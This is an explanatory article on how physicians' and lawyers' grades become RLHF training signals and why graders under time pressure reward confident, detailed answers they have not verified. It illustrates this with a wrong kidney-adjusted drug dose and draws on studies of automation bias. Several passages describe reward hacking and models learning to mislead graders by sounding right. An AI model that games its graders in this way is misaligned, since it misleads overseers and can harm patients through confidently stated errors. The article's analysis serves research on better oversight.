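# When physicians and lawyers reward plausible answers they have not verified

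## How expert grades become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare or score a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the developer adjusts the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one component of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. A newer component is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Programs can rarely check medical or legal advice in this way, so developers still depend on the judgments of knowledgeable people.

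The graders, who score or compare answers, are physicians, lawyers and other professionals. Much of what they grade is long-form answers, which run to several paragraphs and make many separate claims. Graders rarely have time to check every claim, and the unchecked ones still affect the grade by how convincing they sound. Training on these grades can therefore reward answers for looking right, and the model may learn to state its errors more confidently. Most direct evidence on this problem comes from medical question answering, and there is less research on lawyers as graders.

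### One question and two answers

In an invented case, a family doctor asks a chatbot how to treat a urinary infection in an elderly patient with reduced kidney function. The kidneys clear the drug from the body, so this patient needs a lower dose than most people. The developer has the model write two answers.

Answer A is two short paragraphs. It names a suitable drug and gives the correct reduced dose. It adds that the right dose depends on how far kidney function has fallen, and that the doctor should check the latest blood test before prescribing.

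Answer B fills a page, under headings. It names the same drug and correctly covers the length of treatment, side effects, follow-up and an alternative for patients with an allergy, all in an assured tone. But it gives the dose for a patient with healthy kidneys, which is too high for this patient.

The dose in B is wrong, and anyone with a reference book can show it. An omission is harder to find because nothing on the page is wrong. If neither answer listed the signs that the infection has spread and the patient needs a hospital, a grader would notice only if they already knew the list belonged there. Confidence is unjustified when an answer sounds more certain than the facts allow. B has this fault too, because it gives a single dose with no conditions although the doctor never gave a figure for kidney function. That would be overconfident even if the dose happened to suit the patient.

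Each sentence a model adds to avoid an omission can introduce an error, and a hedge that removes unjustified confidence can make an answer seem less useful. Physicians who review answers for OpenAI have to weigh these tradeoffs together. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), they assess whether a response is accurate, complete, appropriately cautious, clear and useful. The company reports more than 260 physicians in this network and more than 700,000 reviewed responses, or roughly 2,700 per physician.

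### Why developers hire professionals

The graders in early RLHF were not specialists. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that set the pattern for later work, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. The prompts included requests for a short story about a bear at the beach and for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A careful layperson can judge answers to prompts like these. Given answers A and B, however, the same person would see a short reply full of conditions and a thorough one, and could not know that the thorough one could harm the patient.

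Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes startups that contract with lawyers, PhD holders and medical doctors to grade AI models' answers. Mercor, one of these startups, told CBS News for *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that its training jobs pay $105 an hour on average, and one of its listings offered up to $350 an hour for expertise in psychiatry. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that offers to civil rights attorneys can reach $400 an hour. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors of all kinds in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

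Models can also produce preference data, and far more cheaply than people can. Lambert notes that in academic studies, this synthetic data performs about as well as human data. Yet the leading labs still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. He estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and he expects buyers to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality.

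A physician knows that kidney function matters but may still miss the wrong dose in B. They may not remember the reduced dose for this drug, and looking it up takes minutes of paid time. Mint reports that Mercor has its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to make sure they don't hand the critique to another AI, as the firm has caught some of them doing.

### What the grader fills in

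In a pairwise choice, the grader reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The two answers and the grader's choice form a preference pair. To collect pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers produces six pairs, and ranking nine produces 36.

A whole-answer score rates each answer with a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7 to evaluate their finished models, along with yes-or-no flags, including one for made-up information. However, they trained their reward model on rankings of answers.

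A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, and the grader decides whether the answer meets each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute one version of the score by dividing the total weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight of all the criteria. At OpenAI, the physicians' feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria that researchers use to measure the company's models.

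Suppose that a physician misses the wrong dose in B and prefers B for its thoroughness. A pairwise comparison records only that preference. Whole-answer scores, perhaps 5 for A and 6 for B, also record the size of the gap, but not the reason for it. If a rubric includes the line "gives a dose suited to reduced kidney function", the physician has to judge the dose directly. Without that line, B may lose no points for the wrong dose. Even with it, a physician who ticks the line from a general impression, without looking up the dose, still gives B credit for the wrong dose.

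### From choices to a reward model

A model writes too many answers during training for a physician to read, so the developer builds a reward model as a substitute. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, r, that predicts how much a grader would like the answer. It usually starts as a copy of a language model, with the part that picks the next word replaced by one that outputs r.

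Graders in the pairwise format never supply such a number, only choices. The usual bridge from one to the other is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rate sports teams from their wins and losses. The probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

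If two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that graders choose each one half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that they choose A about 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would not change it, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

In training, the developer already has the graders' choices and uses the formula to find rewards that make those choices probable. For each preference pair, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the grader's choice. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal rewards, 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. The procedure then changes the reward model's parameters to reduce the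 loss, which raises the rewards of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The pairs that the model predicted wrongly cause the largest changes.

This calculation doesn't check either answer against a drug handbook or a statute. If the physician chose B, the reward model can reduce its loss by giving more credit to anything that distinguishes B from A: the length, the headings, the allergy advice, the lack of hedging, or the wrong dose. A single pair can't show which of these led to the choice, but thousands of pairs can, and the credit then goes to whatever the chosen answers tend to have in common. Gunjal and colleagues, citing several earlier studies, argue that preference-based reward models overfit superficial features such as response length, formatting quirks and annotator biases. The size of the effect on the reward depends on how often graders miss errors, which a later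 section calculates.

Developers of medical models use the same method, with additions. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward model with a separate component for medical accuracy. Manual annotation of factual errors is costly, so the QuarkMed developers first trained a judge model, a language model that scores answers in place of a grader, on samples that people had calibrated by hand. They used its scores of candidate answers to create preference pairs, filtered the pairs, combined them with manually annotated samples, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the mixture. Errors that people overlook can enter this process either when they calibrate samples for the judge model or when they annotate samples for the reward model.

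### From the reward model to a changed policy

In this last stage, the model that writes the answers is called the policy. It starts from a version that has already learned to answer questions by imitating demonstrations. The policy answers a question, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The most common algorithm in the early recipes is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using the reward model to grade every answer.

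The reward model gives one score to the whole answer. If an answer in the style of B scores high, training makes all of it more likely, including both the sound advice on follow-up and the wrong dose. The physician's preference also affects other topics, because a choice about a urinary infection changes the reward model that later scores answers about heart failure and migraine.

If trained on the reward alone, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, including text that no grader ever saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy's probabilities for its answers move away from those of the starting model (a distance called KL divergence). A coefficient sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which applies this pipeline to medical dialogue, treats the penalty as critical in medicine because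 it guards against reward hacking, where a policy earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

For answer B, the penalty is a limited guard because it measures only distance from the starting model, not whether an answer is true. The starting model can already write long, well-organised, confident prose, so moving further in that direction may add little to the penalty. If the reward model favours such prose, the penalty slows the move without reversing it.

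Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, making the winning answer more probable relative to the losing one. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but computes r from the policy's own probabilities relative to those of the starting model. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) lists MedFound among the medical models that DPO has aligned with expert preferences.

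### What a grade is taken to mean

Developers treat the physician's choice as if it meant "this answer is better", but it records only that the answer looked better to this physician in the time they spent on it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities. R* is what the developer truly wants, such as correctness, and establishing it typically takes expert evaluators with no time limit. R^human is the rating an individual gives under time pressure. R^train is the automatic stand-in for that rating, such as a reward model. For the two answers about the infection, R* favours A. If the physician does not check the dose, R^human may favour B. R^train is trained on R^human, and no later stage of the pipeline reintroduces R*.

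Grades also depend on the instructions graders receive. When a potentially harmful request put the criteria in conflict, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers prioritize helpfulness in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, which they considered quite high for such a complex task. But agreement measures only consistency, and physicians who all fail to check the dose in B could still agree perfectly.

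The grades are still some evidence of accuracy. Wen and colleagues gave students ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model was correct. The students' verdicts correlated with the program's actual correctness at 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. But the students could run the program on their own test cases, while the physician who reads answer B has to find a source for the dose.

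## What an expert can check in the time allowed

A family doctor who treats urinary infections every week knows the usual drug, its ordinary dose and the signs that the infection has reached the kidneys. The doctor would probably notice an error in any of these while reading an answer. But many doctors would have to look up a reduced dose, an interaction between uncommon drugs, the size of an effect in a clinical trial or the current wording of a guideline. Guidelines change, so a doctor who relies on memory can mark a correct answer wrong because it follows the new version.

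Verification means checking a claim against a source or by independent work. Recognising a familiar fact comes close to that, since the doctor once learned it from a source. But many claims in a long answer, such as the wrong dose in answer B, are neither familiar enough to recognise nor odd enough to raise suspicion. The doctor believes them because they fit with what the doctor knows.

Experts can catch errors in subjects they know well. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists, who each perform at least ten cataract operations a week, to edit GPT-4o's draft answers to patients' questions about the surgery. A surgeon corrected one draft's claim that no needle goes into the eye, because some steps of the operation do use needles. Where another draft prescribed six hours without food, a surgeon pointed out that two are enough under local anaesthetic.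 Neither correction needed a reference book. Graders have less of this knowledge when the questions go beyond their daily work.

### Longer answers give the grader more to check

Models write much longer answers than physicians do. In *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected conversations between patients and verified physicians on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum, and put the patients' questions to five models. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words, GPT-5's averaged 386, and the other four models' averaged between 227 and 330. Volunteers on a forum have reasons to be brief, so 62 words shouldn't be taken as the right length for a good answer, but other settings show the same pattern. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers to questions about drug therapy, found a median of 77 words for physicians and 186 for a chatbot. *A scoping review of studies on secure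 messaging through patient portals* also found that AI-drafted replies to patients were generally longer than clinicians' own.

The extra words might be worth checking if they made the answers better. Munnangi and Savage had GPT-4o mark each answer against the physician's reply. GPT-5 wrote the longest answers and got the best marks, with 41.2 percent fully correct. Within each model, though, the correlation between length and score was slightly negative for GPT-4o (−0.09) and close to zero for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weak evidence that the additions were useless, because a judge model that uses a short forum reply as its answer key may overlook useful additions. It does suggest that a grader can't assume a model's longer answers are better.

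Looking up the claims in an answer takes far longer than reading it. At 250 words a minute, GPT-5's average answer takes about a minute and a half to read, and the average physician's takes 15 seconds. If there is about one checkable claim in every 13 words, the physician's answer contains about five and GPT-5's contains about 30.

### How often a grader would notice one error

Suppose an answer makes 30 checkable claims, one of which is false. The grader has time to look up two claims, picks them at random, and always finds out whether each is true. If the false claim isn't one of the two, the grader has a 15 percent chance of spotting it from memory. These figures are assumptions chosen for illustration.

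The grader misses the error if both lookups land on other claims, which has a probability of 28/30, and memory also fails, which has a probability of 0.85. The detection rate, the share of answers containing an error in which the grader notices it, is therefore

$$1 - 0.85 \times \frac{28}{30} \approx 0.21$$

Memory alone would have given 15 percent, so six minutes of work, at three minutes per lookup, adds less than six percentage points. With *n* claims, *k* lookups and a chance *m* of spotting the error from memory, the general formula is

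$$D = 1 - (1 - m)\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

The table keeps *m* at 15 percent and varies the length of the answer and the number of lookups.

| Claims in the answer | No lookups | 2 lookups | 5 lookups | 10 lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 15% | 26% | 43% | 72% |
| 30 | 15% | 21% | 29% | 43% |
| 60 | 15% | 18% | 22% | 29% |

With two lookups, a grader would catch an error in an answer of the physicians' typical length about half the time. For an even chance of catching an error in the 30-claim answer, the grader would need 13 lookups, or 39 minutes. A 90 percent chance would take 27 lookups, or 81 minutes. In a pairwise comparison, the grader has to check two answers in the same time. If the grader looks up one claim in each, the chance of catching an error in either one is 18 percent.

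A longer answer usually contains more errors too. If models make errors at the same rate per claim, an answer with 60 claims has two false ones. With two lookups, the grader misses each false claim with a probability of 0.82, and so misses 1.6 on average, compared with 0.8 in the answer with 30 claims.

Assuming random lookups understates what an expert can detect, because a physician has some idea of where answers tend to go wrong. If the false claim is one of ten statements about doses and interactions, and the grader uses both lookups on these ten, detection rises to 1 − 0.85 × 8/10, or 32 percent. The same judgment can also mislead, because graders look up what seems doubtful, and a confident sentence in a well-organised answer may not seem doubtful. If nothing about the false claim prompts a lookup, the rate falls back to 15 percent. The same happens with an omission, because there is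 no statement to look up.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 15 percent. If the grader had a 50 percent chance of spotting the error from memory, they would detect it 53 percent of the time with two lookups. The real chance depends on the grader, the topic and the error, so experiments with clinicians are a better guide than any assumed figure.

### Half an hour per question

Some clinicians have had far more than six minutes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five collections of long solutions in which experts marked the errors. The collections are meant for research on how people can supervise models on problems that are hard to check. One, Adversarial MedQA, has 319 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions. The researchers chose mostly questions that GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview) got wrong, 255 of the 319 by MedQA's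 answer key. They also made sure the answers did not appear on the first page of a Google search.

For each question, GPT-4 had written a long answer that usually commented on all five options. Two clinicians read it, evaluated its reasoning and each gave their own answer without seeing the key. Clinician 1 was the same person for every question, an international medical resident who had passed the MRCP(UK), a British postgraduate exam. The second clinician came from a pool of nine, mostly general practitioners in the UK. The clinicians could use anything they found online, and they reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question.

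Recchia and colleagues report how often the clinicians agreed with GPT-4, which lets us calculate the minimum number of wrong answers they shared. Clinician 1 agreed with GPT-4 on 69.1 percent of the first 149 questions and 57.6 percent of the last 170, or 201 questions in total. GPT-4 was right on only 64 of the 319 questions, so Clinician 1 must have chosen the same wrong answer on at least 137, about 54 percent of the 255 questions GPT-4 got wrong.

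The second clinicians agreed with GPT-4 on 172 questions, 53.7 percent of the first batch and 54.1 percent of the last. Even if they agreed with all of its correct answers, they also agreed with at least 108 of its wrong ones, or about 42 percent of the wrong answers.

The totals also set an upper limit on shared errors. Clinician 1 agreed with the key on 166 questions and could not agree with both the key and the model where they differed, so Clinician 1 shared at most 145 of the model's wrong answers. The second clinicians shared at most 127. So with half an hour and a web browser, Clinician 1 still shared 54 to 57 percent of the model's errors, and the second clinicians shared 42 to 50 percent.

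These detection rates don't describe ordinary medical answers, because Recchia and colleagues picked questions that a capable model had failed, and such questions are probably hard for doctors too. The clinicians had mostly trained for British practice, while the answer key follows American practice. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the key's answer, and the researchers flagged these as unreliable because the key might be wrong. Without those 97, Clinician 1 still shared at least 40 of the model's remaining wrong answers, about a quarter of them. But that figure is too favourable to the clinicians, because a question was kept only if at least one of them agreed with the key.

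GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would get many of these questions right. There would be fewer errors to find, but the remaining ones would not necessarily be easier to spot. A more serious limit is that every clinician saw the model's answer. Without a group that worked alone, no one can tell how many of the shared errors came from the model's argument and how many the clinicians would have made anyway.

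Before the last 170 questions, the researchers warned the clinicians that the model got only 20 percent of the set right, but the clinicians still had to work out which answers were wrong. Clinician 1's agreement with the model then fell from 69.1 to 57.6 percent, and agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6 to 57.6 percent. The second clinicians' results hardly changed, although different members of the pool may have answered the two batches. Even after the warning, both groups agreed with the model on more than half of the questions, whereas a clinician who always followed the answer key would have agreed with it on about 20 percent.

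### When physicians receive wrong advice

Randomised trials can separate the effect of a model's advice from the difficulty of the question. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned such a trial to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or 12.5 minutes per case, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

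The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 73.3 percent for the physicians who received flawed recommendations and 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than 14 points, and would be about 28 if the other three showed no difference.

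However, the comparison group had correct advice, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial therefore can't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed recommendations than they would have with none.

An older study, of an imaging model rather than a language model, does include a baseline without AI. McKnight's Senior Living reports that clinicians working unaided got 73.0 percent of diagnoses right. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that their accuracy fell to 61.7 percent when researchers showed them predictions from a systematically biased model, and was 63.9 percent when the predictions came with explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. In an accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera and colleagues warned that the usual time pressure on clinicians would probably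 make such errors worse.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious each image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8 percent correctly and the most experienced 45.5 percent, still less than half. The task was quite different from reading a page of medical advice, and real products may be wrong less often.

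Whether experts form their own view before seeing an answer may also matter. A physician who first diagnoses a case alone can compare the model's advice with their own conclusion, but a grader normally starts from the answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view, and explanations that came first had an especially strong effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that users defer more as an output becomes harder to check. These findings suggest that a grader who reads a long, well-argued answer without first working out their own is in a poor position to disagree with it.

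But physicians in these trials used advice to solve a case, whereas graders only judge the advice itself. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* suggests that people can be influenced by an answer and still give it a low mark. When a model's response was biased, physicians' second attempts at a diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. Yet the same physicians were more likely to rate the biased responses as neutral or negative. The estimates are very imprecise (one odds ratio of 46 has a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868).

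*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of whether a hint about where to look would help. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numeric rating and a traffic-light colour, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one worked. The case-by-case signal plausibly directed physicians' limited attention to the cases that needed it, which the general warning in Adversarial MedQA could not do.

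### Reviewing a draft for errors

Clinicians increasingly review text that a model has written for them, which is more like grading than diagnosis is. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But these notes record what someone said, so a reviewer who was present or has a recording can spot many errors without consulting medical literature. In simulations of newer systems that draft notes from a conversation, clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

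*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three published audits of AI-drafted notes in which omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of all errors. *For the record* concludes that omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to find. But in an experiment by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues also cite, physicians caught planted omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. Whether reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements is therefore an open question.

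Physicians do better when finding errors is the whole task. For *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark of clinical notes, two doctors read 569 notes without the answer key. They decided whether each note contained an error, identified the sentence and proposed a correction. Both detected errors more accurately than the best model tested at the time, a version of Claude. The doctors knew they were looking for a mistake in a single sentence. A grader who has to assess accuracy, tone, completeness and usefulness together must divide their attention, and often the answer contains no error.

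Even with ample time, experts may disagree about what counts as an error. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians judging whether clinicians' work contained an error agreed with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *FindTheFlaws*, two doctors who could consult the internet and colleagues reviewed 2,383 sentences from model-written arguments about surgical cases. At least one of them found a serious problem in 1,077 sentences, but in 479 of these, or 44 percent, the other found none. Some of these differences are probably misses, and others are honest disagreements about medicine, but a developer who receives only the grades can't easily tell which are which.

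In one part of the study by Sharma and colleagues, ophthalmologists could edit GPT-4o's drafts directly, and they changed only 34 of 144. They spent an average of 27.9 seconds on each answer, and 50.2 seconds on the ones they edited. They therefore spent an average of about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, which is enough time to read about 60 words but not to look anything up.

Most of these drafts were good, so leaving them alone was usually reasonable. Other ophthalmologists, who did not know how the answers had been written, later rated the edited drafts higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than the answers doctors had written from scratch. The surgeons also knew the subject and could recognise much of what they read.

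In their comments, however, the doctors described a lower standard than verification. They said they often skipped corrections when a draft was "not completely wrong". One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath, but left the draft's advice of one week unchanged. Another called the drafts a "maze of information" where it was hard to decide what to add and what to delete. If graders apply the same standard, a high mark may mean only that the grader found nothing bad enough to object to.

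A careful review can use up the time a draft was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers used a tool they developed to compare AI-generated replies with those of health professionals, and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing the drafts than writing replies themselves. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that the drafts were often too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details that physicians had to catch. The ophthalmologists spent less time editing than writing, but they left three quarters of the drafts unchanged.

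### What checking would cost

Developers who hire professionals by the hour pay for the time each lookup takes. At Mercor's reported average of $105 an hour, the 29 minutes that clinicians spent on each Adversarial MedQA question would cost about $51. The 13 lookups needed for an even chance of finding one error among 30 claims would cost about $68 for one answer, or about $137 for both answers in a preference pair.

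If OpenAI's physicians had spent 29 minutes on each of the 700,000 responses they have reviewed, the work would have taken about 338,000 hours and cost about $36 million at Mercor's rate. Each of the 260 physicians would have worked about 1,300 hours. At the ophthalmologists' pace of 28 seconds per response, the same reviews would have taken about 5,400 hours and cost less than $600,000. OpenAI's real figures may lie between these or outside them, since its physicians may have had other time limits and rates of pay.

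Vendors also learn little from recorded hours about how graders spent them. Mercor's time-tracking software can show that a physician worked on an answer for ten minutes. In that time, the physician could have looked up three doses, or reread the answer several times and found it more convincing each time.

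## What physicians reward when they compare medical answers

When a physician prefers one answer to another, the developer receives that choice and, at most, a short comment. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected both from clinicians through a website of the same name. Clinicians type in their own questions, and two randomly chosen, unnamed models answer side by side. Clinicians can prefer either answer, call a tie or reject both, and can add a reason.

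By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences among 12 models. The site verified American users through a professional network or their national provider number, but accepted foreign credentials without checking them. Of the users who stated a qualification, more than 84 percent were doctors, and 62 percent of the clinicians had held a licence for at least five years. They volunteered and asked their own questions, so they had a reason to care about the answers, but they did not have to read them closely.

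The clinicians explained 153 of their preferences, just under 10 percent. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, sorted the explanations into categories. About a third concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy and clinical validity, and about a tenth references and current guidelines. But when clinicians asked for documentation, such as note templates, 75 percent of the explanations concerned detail. When they asked for help explaining something to patients, 60 percent concerned clear presentation.

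Some of the comments on accuracy show expertise. One clinician recognised the structure in a microscope image as a neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, and pointed out that one model had described a balloon-shaped object that wasn't there. Another noticed that a model had cited a reference that did not exist. Comments on detail tend to be vaguer, such as "Model A has more detailed information."

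These proportions don't show that clinicians value detail above accuracy, because a clinician can give accuracy as a reason only after noticing that one answer is less accurate. If both answers seem correct, detail is a sensible tiebreaker. But if the clinician has missed an error in one of them, the more detailed answer may be the wrong one.

### Less than a minute for two long answers

Clinicians on MedArena spent a median of 55 seconds evaluating a pair of answers, and a mean of 2.5 minutes. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and the rejected ones 3,804. A typical pair therefore has about 8,200 characters, or about 1,365 words at six characters per word, including the space. Reading them at 250 words a minute, the speed assumed earlier, would take about five and a half minutes, and only the slowest tenth took longer than that. In 55 seconds, the same reader would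 get through about 230 words, or a sixth of the pair.

Clinicians may have read more than this suggests. The answers appear as the models write them, and the voting buttons appear only when both have finished. Wu and colleagues don't say when timing started, so some clinicians may have read much of the text before then. Many also didn't need to read everything. For example, one question in the study asked for the dose of propofol before intubation, and a clinician could find the number in each answer and ignore the rest.

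Wu and colleagues see the times as evidence that the physicians chose carefully, since lay users of LM Arena, a similar site for general questions, typically spend only a few seconds on a choice. A minute is better than a few seconds, but it is too short to verify even one claim. At the rates assumed earlier, looking up one claim would take three minutes, and the pair of answers would contain about 105 checkable claims.

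### What style controls can and cannot rule out

If clinicians simply chose the longer or better-formatted answer, the website's ranking of models would be a ranking of their formatting. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding features of style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(r_A - r_B + \sum_k \beta_k x_k\Big)$$

Here *r* is a rating for each model, not for a single answer. Each *x* measures how much more of one feature the first answer has than the second, and each β is the weight clinicians appear to give that feature when choosing. The features were length, headers, lists, bold text and citations.

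The ratings with and without these controls correlated at 0.96, so style explains little of the ranking. Some gaps shrank after the adjustment. In one table, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 257 points to 161. But each rating is uncertain by roughly 50 points in either direction, so this change may be mostly noise.

Individual choices were more sensitive to style than the ranking was. If two models have equal ratings and one answer has one standard deviation more bold text, the fitted weight of 0.631 predicts that clinicians will prefer that answer 65 percent of the time. For an answer with more lists, the prediction is 40 percent. For a longer answer, it is 53 percent, but the confidence interval runs from 48 to 58 percent, so the study found no clear effect of length after accounting for the other features. When Wu and colleagues looked at length alone,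 preferred answers were significantly longer. Longer answers tend to contain more bold text and lists, which makes it hard to separate these effects with 1,571 choices.

None of these controls can show that the preferred answers were true, because the formula does not measure truth. After adjusting for style, the model's rating still reflects everything else clinicians liked, including correct facts, useful advice and errors that sounded right. If answer B had no headings and were the same length as answer A, a regression like this would have no style difference left to adjust for, but a physician who did not check B's wrong dose could still prefer B for its advice on allergies.

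Controlling for length can also take away credit that an answer deserved, because an answer that covers a dangerous drug interaction has to be longer than one that leaves it out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians might favour persuasive answers that are incorrect. Measuring how often this happens would require someone to check the answers, but MedArena collects only preferences.

### Physicians and chatbots on Reddit

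Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, gave ChatGPT 195 questions from r/AskDocs that a verified physician had answered. They collected the chatbot's replies in December 2022. Three licensed health professionals judged each pair of replies without being told who had written which. They chose the better reply, then rated both for the quality of the information and for empathy. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6 percent of the 585 evaluations.

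The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's averaged 211. The preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4 percent when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and to 62.0 percent when it was among the longest quarter. Length therefore seems to explain part of the preference, although physicians who wrote more may also have thought harder about the question.

The evaluators saw the patient's question and the two replies. Ayers and colleagues don't mention giving them any reference materials. Accuracy counted only as part of the quality rating and the overall choice, and nobody separately assessed whether the replies contained invented information. The evaluators also coauthored the study, which could have influenced their judgments.

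In one published example, a patient had swallowed a toothpick. The chatbot replied that if the patient had no symptoms, it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. A lack of symptoms can't establish that, and the physician had written that the toothpick was probably in the intestines by then. Both replies advised the patient to seek care if pain developed. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply and rated its quality 4.67 out of 5 on average, against 3.33 for the physician's.

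In another example, about a head injury, all three evaluators again preferred the chatbot's reply, even though they rated the quality of the physician's information higher, at 4.67 against 4.33. They probably chose it for its empathy, which they rated 4.67 against the physician's 2.33. A developer who recorded only their overall choice would not know that the physician's reply had scored higher for information quality.

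Later studies found similar preferences. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot higher for quality, empathy and trust. Its replies were more structured than the physicians', contained more biomedical information and seemed less hurried. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above Reddit replies from users tagged as physicians in nine of ten areas. The exception was the use of references. But a few lines from a forum volunteer are a low standard, which a model can beat with answers that are good or merely fuller.

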